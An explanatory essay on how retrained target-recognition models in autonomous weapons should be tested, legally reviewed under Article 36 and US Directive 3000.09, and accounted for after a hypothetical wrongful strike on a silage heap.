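Combat produces few reliable error rates, so armies have to judge a weapon mainly by tests they run beforehand. A test is evidence about one version of the software, in conditions like those tested. After every update, both the lawyer who reviews the weapon and the officer who launches it need to know how much of that evidence still applies.

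### What a test result covers

Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines an uncrewed vehicle with a machine gun that picks its own targets. It tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Buchan would give commanders a checklist so that they send the vehicle out only in the conditions where it did well. If engineers then retrain its software, it may do better or worse in any of those conditions, so the checklist may no longer be correct.

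Suppose testers show a weapon 300 civilian vehicles, each in a separate scene, and it never mistakes one for a target. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A weapon that bad would therefore pass only about one time in twenty, so the testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure, the highest rate p that the result leaves plausible comes from

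(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used, and that the weapon stays the same throughout. If Monday's version passes 200 trials and Tuesday's version passes 100, testers cannot count them as 300 trials of one weapon. The evidence for Tuesday's version shows only that its failure rate is probably below about 3%.

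An error rate just under 1% would still allow almost one wrong selection per search in the circle of farmland with 95 civilian vehicles. Testers need 300 trials without a mistake to support a rate below 1%, or about 475 if the weapon makes one mistake. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes 3,000 trials without a mistake.

Somebody still has to decide which failure rate is acceptable, and experts are reluctant to name one. Bryan Jack, a US Army lawyer, describes a May 2025 symposium in *The Law and LAWS*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's centre for the law of war. None of the technical experts there was willing to specify what accuracy to expect from lethal autonomous weapons, even ten to fifteen years ahead. One expert mentioned studies of a "dial" that would let commanders accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed targets, or the reverse. Such a dial would change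 a weapon's error rates without retraining, so a test at one setting would not cover another.

### Testing an update within hours

The symposium also worked through a scenario about deception, which Andrew McKee, a US Army lawyer, and Christina Colclough, who teaches law at West Point, describe in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. In it, an enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the other side's autonomous weapons stop recognising the tanks as military objectives. Engineers can retrain the model on pictures of tanks with tyres. The troops need the update quickly, sometimes within hours.

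American policy requires retesting when a weapon system changes. In the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense states that after initial operational testing "any further changes to the system will undergo appropriate V&V and T&E" (verification and validation, and test and evaluation). The sentence does not mention machine learning, but "any" plainly includes a retrained model. "Appropriate" is much more open to interpretation. The retest is meant to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded", but the directive's glossary does not define those features, so an engineer could read the phrase as covering the self-destruct mechanism but not the ability to recognise a bus.

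The directive also tells testers to identify any new "operating states", meaning changes in the status of the system, such as a new search mode. Retraining a model can change what the weapon attacks without creating a new operating state, because the weapon still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order. Testers who looked only for new states would miss this change, which is the most important effect of the update.

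When a weapon gets a new recognition model, engineers can keep the test evidence about its wings and warhead, which the model does not alter. They have to repeat the recognition test for every class, including those the update was not supposed to affect, because retraining can make a model worse at identifying classes it used to identify correctly. They also have to retest whatever depends on the labels, such as the ranking of targets and the conditions for aborting an attack, and check that the new model runs fast enough on the weapon's computer.

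How long this takes depends on whether the testers use stored images or real flights. With five kinds of civilian vehicle in four conditions (summer and snow, by day and by night), testing each combination 300 times takes 6,000 images. A computer that processes ten images a second would finish in ten minutes. Collecting and labelling the images takes far longer, but an army can do most of that before the war. If each flight takes 20 minutes, a team could make only 18 in six hours, and 18 successes would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 15%. A same-day update therefore has to rely almost entirely on images, which cannot show how the whole weapon behaves in the air.

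A *regression test* runs a new version through the tests that the old one passed, to check whether the update has broken anything. It can miss kinds of mistake that the old version was unlikely to make. For example, a model retrained to recognise tanks that the enemy has covered with tyres might mistake a silage heap for a tank, because farmers often use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over their silage (fermented grass for cattle). The old test set probably contains few such heaps or none, because a model was unlikely to confuse them with tanks before the enemy began using tyres. The retrained model could therefore pass every old test and then attack a silage heap.

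Frequent updates also make it more likely that a bad version will pass testing. A version with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials. If a unit installs five such versions a day for four days, and tests each on fresh images, the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 63%. Reusing the same images raises the risk further, because engineers who adjust a model until it passes have partly fitted it to the test.

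Monitoring after release could catch some of these faults, and the directive requires it, but practice is less consistent. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, including some that identify targets. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, so in some cases nobody may have decided yet.

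### What Article 36 requires

Testers measure how a weapon behaves, and lawyers then decide whether a force may use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this *legal review* whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new way of fighting. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state can therefore approve a weapon with conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns.

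More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out such reviews. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. It denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind it even as a non-party. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict.

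American reviewers ask whether a weapon is designed to cause unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate, or belongs to a prohibited category. A rifle can pass review on those questions alone because the soldier who fires it applies the targeting rules. If a weapon identifies targets by itself, reviewers also have to consider whether its recognition model is good enough for people using the weapon to follow those rules.

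Buchan would extend legal reviews to decision-support systems that help people choose targets, because these systems affect an army's offensive capability even if a person makes the final decision. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. Retraining a system like Maven might therefore require a review in a country bound by Article 36 but not in the United States, unless American lawyers regarded the system as part of a weapon.

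The Protocol does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one. McKee and Colclough explain that under US Army rules, soldiers who modify a fielded weapon invalidate its original legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. In the tyre scenario, the weapon is still meant to attack tanks, so its intended use has not changed. The effects are harder to judge, because the engineers want to restore the old ones but may have made the weapon attack silage heaps too.

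### Three ways to speed up the review

If the change invalidates the opinion, the Army's National Security Law Division has to write a new one. McKee and Colclough call this central process a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front, and they propose three alternatives.

One proposal is to let legal advisers in the units carry out preliminary reviews, with final approval moving up the legal chain as the weapon matures. Lower levels would gain more authority during combat operations. A brigade's lawyer might know that the area is full of dairy farms, which a lawyer in Washington would have no reason to consider. But the brigade's lawyer also works alongside the commander who wants the update by nightfall, and may be unable to interpret the test results. Buchan accepts that commanders can conduct reviews with their legal advisers, but doubts that they will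 always have the technical knowledge to review a weapon that uses AI, or access to people who have it.

McKee and Colclough would also consider delegating some categories of review to the headquarters of a theatre of war. In one version, central lawyers would review the base system and theatre lawyers would review later modifications. This version looks best suited to retraining, because the first review could specify which changes the theatre may approve. A theatre headquarters can also employ a few engineers, which a brigade usually cannot. McKee and Colclough also want a stricter definition of a substantial modification, but they leave open when retraining on new enemy tactics should count as one.

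Their remaining proposal keeps the decision at the centre but gives it to a streamlined board, which would have the most expertise. The board could fast-track critical cases, with AI helping to screen and rank them. The screening would have to use test results, because nobody can tell whether an update is legally significant until testers have measured what it changed. A short description such as "added images of tanks with tyres" makes the update sound harmless.

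The Pentagon has already shortened reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a memorandum of 28 September 2026 sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews, counted from when reviewers receive the information they need. According to the department's release, carried in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the armed services will repeat a safety review only if the system, its configuration or its intended use is different, or if a material change has introduced a new risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memorandum in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

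Ten days is fast for a legal review but too slow against an enemy who changes tactics every week. The memorandum also allows interim or time-limited approvals if testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. That would suit the tyre update, which a theatre lawyer could approve for 48 hours in an area without farms while testers collected pictures of silage heaps.

### When a change needs a new review

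Even with faster reviews, someone must still decide which changes need one. Learning after deployment makes this decision difficult because the weapon may change before anyone can examine the change. Legal writers call this *in situ* learning when the weapon does it by itself.

One legal argument is that Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before they reach the battlefield, so a review that covers only what a weapon has already learned comes too late. Under this argument, periodic reviews after deployment are lawful only if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. The greater the legal risk in what it could learn, the tighter the limits on its learning have to be. A weapon might be allowed to learn to aim ahead of a moving vehicle, since this only makes it better at the task that reviewers approved. If it learned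 to fire closer to civilians than reviewers had assumed, it would need a new review, even if it hit more targets as a result.

The argument is consistent with the purpose of the article, but applying it would be very demanding for reviewers, who would have to predict what a recognition model might learn from images that nobody has seen yet. If 50 drones each learned separately, there would soon be 50 different weapons to review. In practice, this would come close to requiring most recognition models to stay fixed between reviews.

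Buchan places a lighter burden on states. He considers a modified weapon new only if the change is material, and rejects the view that lawyers must review AI weapons continuously. Australia's official guide, by contrast, extends reviews across the whole life of an autonomous weapon. In Buchan's examples, software that defends a network needs a new review if programmers alter it to attack the enemy's network, but a drone that engineers make lighter to save fuel does not. Retraining falls between these cases because the weapon keeps its function but makes different mistakes.

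The approaches give similar results in simple cases. Suppose one update adds pictures of tyre-covered tanks to the existing class "tank", and tests that include silage heaps show no more false alarms than before. Suppose another adds "fuel lorry" as a new target class.

| Update | McKee and Colclough's proposals | Periodic reviews that anticipate learning | Buchan's test of material change |
|---|---|---|---|
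| Tanks with tyres | Unit or theatre lawyers check it against the original review | No new review, because the risk to civilians has not grown | Probably no new review |
| Fuel lorries | Unit lawyers may draft a review, but a higher level approves it unless it has delegated the power | New review before use | New review, with technical experts |

Fuel lorries need more attention because civilian ones look similar and are far more common. Adding them could also require new approval from senior Pentagon officials under Directive 3000.09. The directive requires this if an autonomous weapon's algorithms, "intended target sets, or expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Tyres on tanks are a countermeasure, so even the smaller update could need new approval if the original covered only bare tanks. Officials can avoid this by approving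 a weapon for a realistic range of disguises from the start.

The approaches give different answers if the tyre update doubles the number of silage heaps that the model labels as tanks. The argument from timing would require a new review because the risk to civilians has grown. Buchan's test should too, though a lawyer who considered only the weapon's function might call the change immaterial. McKee and Colclough would give the decision to someone closer to the front, whose answer would depend on whether anyone had tested the model on silage heaps.

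None of the three helps much with a weapon that retrains itself during a mission. McKee and Colclough assume that soldiers make the change. Buchan warns that a learning system may develop unlawful behaviour that testing did not reveal, and would let reviewers confine it to stable surroundings, require direct human control or forbid its use. Under the argument from timing, such a weapon would be allowed only within limits that reviewers had examined before launch, which is close to the clause on mission parameters that diplomats discussed in Geneva.

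### Who answers for a wrong identification

Suppose the tyre update reaches the weapons after six hours. The next morning, one of them attacks a silage heap and kills two farm workers. An inquiry would need to establish what each person behind the strike knew and could have prevented.

The *commander* knew that the order covered farmland and that the model was less than a day old, but probably didn't know that the test images contained no silage heaps. The commander could have asked what the update had changed, or kept the weapon away from farms until somebody could answer.

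The *operator* may have known only that the weapon was ready. With a working link and a clear picture of the heap, the operator could have called off the attack, but could do nothing after launch if the enemy was jamming the link.

The *developer* knew what was in the training data, and had the best chance of realising that a model trained on tyres might react to other tyres. An hour collecting pictures of farmyards might have saved two lives. But the developer did not set the deadline or choose where the weapon would fly. American policy may also make it easier for a company to argue that its responsibility ended on delivery. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* reports that President Trump's June memorandum calls for contract clauses to ensure that no company can "materially modify" the AI that national security agencies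 rely on. If only the armed forces can install an update, they decide whether to install it.

The *data labeller* might have marked a picture of a tyre heap as a tank. This mistake would be a direct cause of the deaths, yet the labeller may have seen the picture as one small grey image among hundreds, without knowing it would be used to train a weapon. A second labeller could have caught the mistake, but only the project's managers could have assigned one.

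The *approving authority* saw the test results and had the power to refuse. Of the five, this official was probably best placed to prevent the strike, by asking which civilian objects the testers had included, but may have felt pressure not to ask. Under the counter-drone memorandum, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, and anyone who denies a request to use such a system must document the reasons and send them to a task force. Under similar rules for model updates, an official would have to justify a refusal more fully than an approval, unless something later went wrong.

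All five may have acted reasonably on what they knew. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a court might convict none of them, and punishing the weapon would be pointless. Two people are dead because of a choice that no human made or foresaw, and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Critics call this a *responsibility gap*. Learning widens the gap, because the more a weapon's behaviour comes from its own experience, the less any person chose it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to accountability and other concerns.

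Defenders of existing law reply that somebody is always answerable. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces, and may owe compensation, even if no court can convict an individual. Commanders are responsible for the decision to launch. If they could not anticipate what the weapon would attack in that setting, they were at fault for using it. The Pentagon says publicly that its AI "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", NDTV reports. Jack argues that existing law already ensures appropriate use of autonomous weapons, and observes that states have generally been able to use them without breaking it.

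That observation is weak evidence, because few autonomous strikes leave enough traces for anyone to check. The reply about states is also incomplete. An honest and reasonable mistake may not violate the law, so a state could accept responsibility for violations in general and then deny that a particular strike was one. And a commander can be in charge of a decision without having the information to make it well. Blaming that commander for a fault in the test set would not make the next update safer.

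Still, the gap is fairly small if people approve each version between missions. Somebody had the chance to examine the model that killed the farm workers, and an army can decide beforehand who that person is and give them enough time and authority to refuse approval. The argument for a gap is much stronger when a weapon retrains itself in flight, because nobody can examine the new version before the weapon uses it. Even then, officials chose to field the weapon and could have foreseen that it would change in ways they had not checked. They are answerable for taking that risk, though this responsibility is more remote than responsibility for an identification.

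### The records an inquiry would need

Investigators can test these claims about who knew what only if the army has kept the evidence. For the silage heap, they would need at least the following:

| Record | What investigators could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings on the weapon | Whether it ran the approved model at the approved threshold |
| Training images and labels, with the name of each labeller | Whether somebody had labelled a tyre heap as a tank |
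| Test results for each class and condition | Whether anyone had tested for this mistake |
| Approvals, with the evidence that each official saw | Who could have refused the update, and on what grounds |
| The commander's order | Whether the weapon went somewhere the approval did not cover |
| Sensor images, scores and link status | What the weapon detected, and whether the operator could have stopped it |

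With the exact model and the original image, investigators could rerun the identification, then run the previous version on the same image to find out whether the update had caused the mistake. Without the model, they would have to guess. A full set of records would show who could have noticed the mistake, but it might not explain why the network identified the heap as a tank, since engineers often cannot trace how it reaches a result.

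The United States already requires some of these records. Directive 3000.09 requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, notes that the 2012 directive had no such clause and links its addition to the opacity of deep neural networks. A more detailed Pentagon instruction took effect in September 2026. It requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers programmers who write code with AI, so it does not clearly apply to a recognition model that a unit retrains in the field, though it could easily be extended to do so.

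Limited storage doesn't justify leaving versions out. At 16 megabytes each, the size in the federated learning experiment, five versions a day for a year would take up about 29 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Sensor logs are harder to keep, since the explosion usually destroys them and a jammed weapon cannot send them back first. An outside inquiry might also never learn what conditions the legal reviewers had set, because states usually keep their reviews confidential.

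A weapon that retrained itself on the way to the farm would leave the worst record. The model that chose the heap would have existed for a few minutes on a computer that the explosion destroyed, so investigators could rerun only the version approved before launch.
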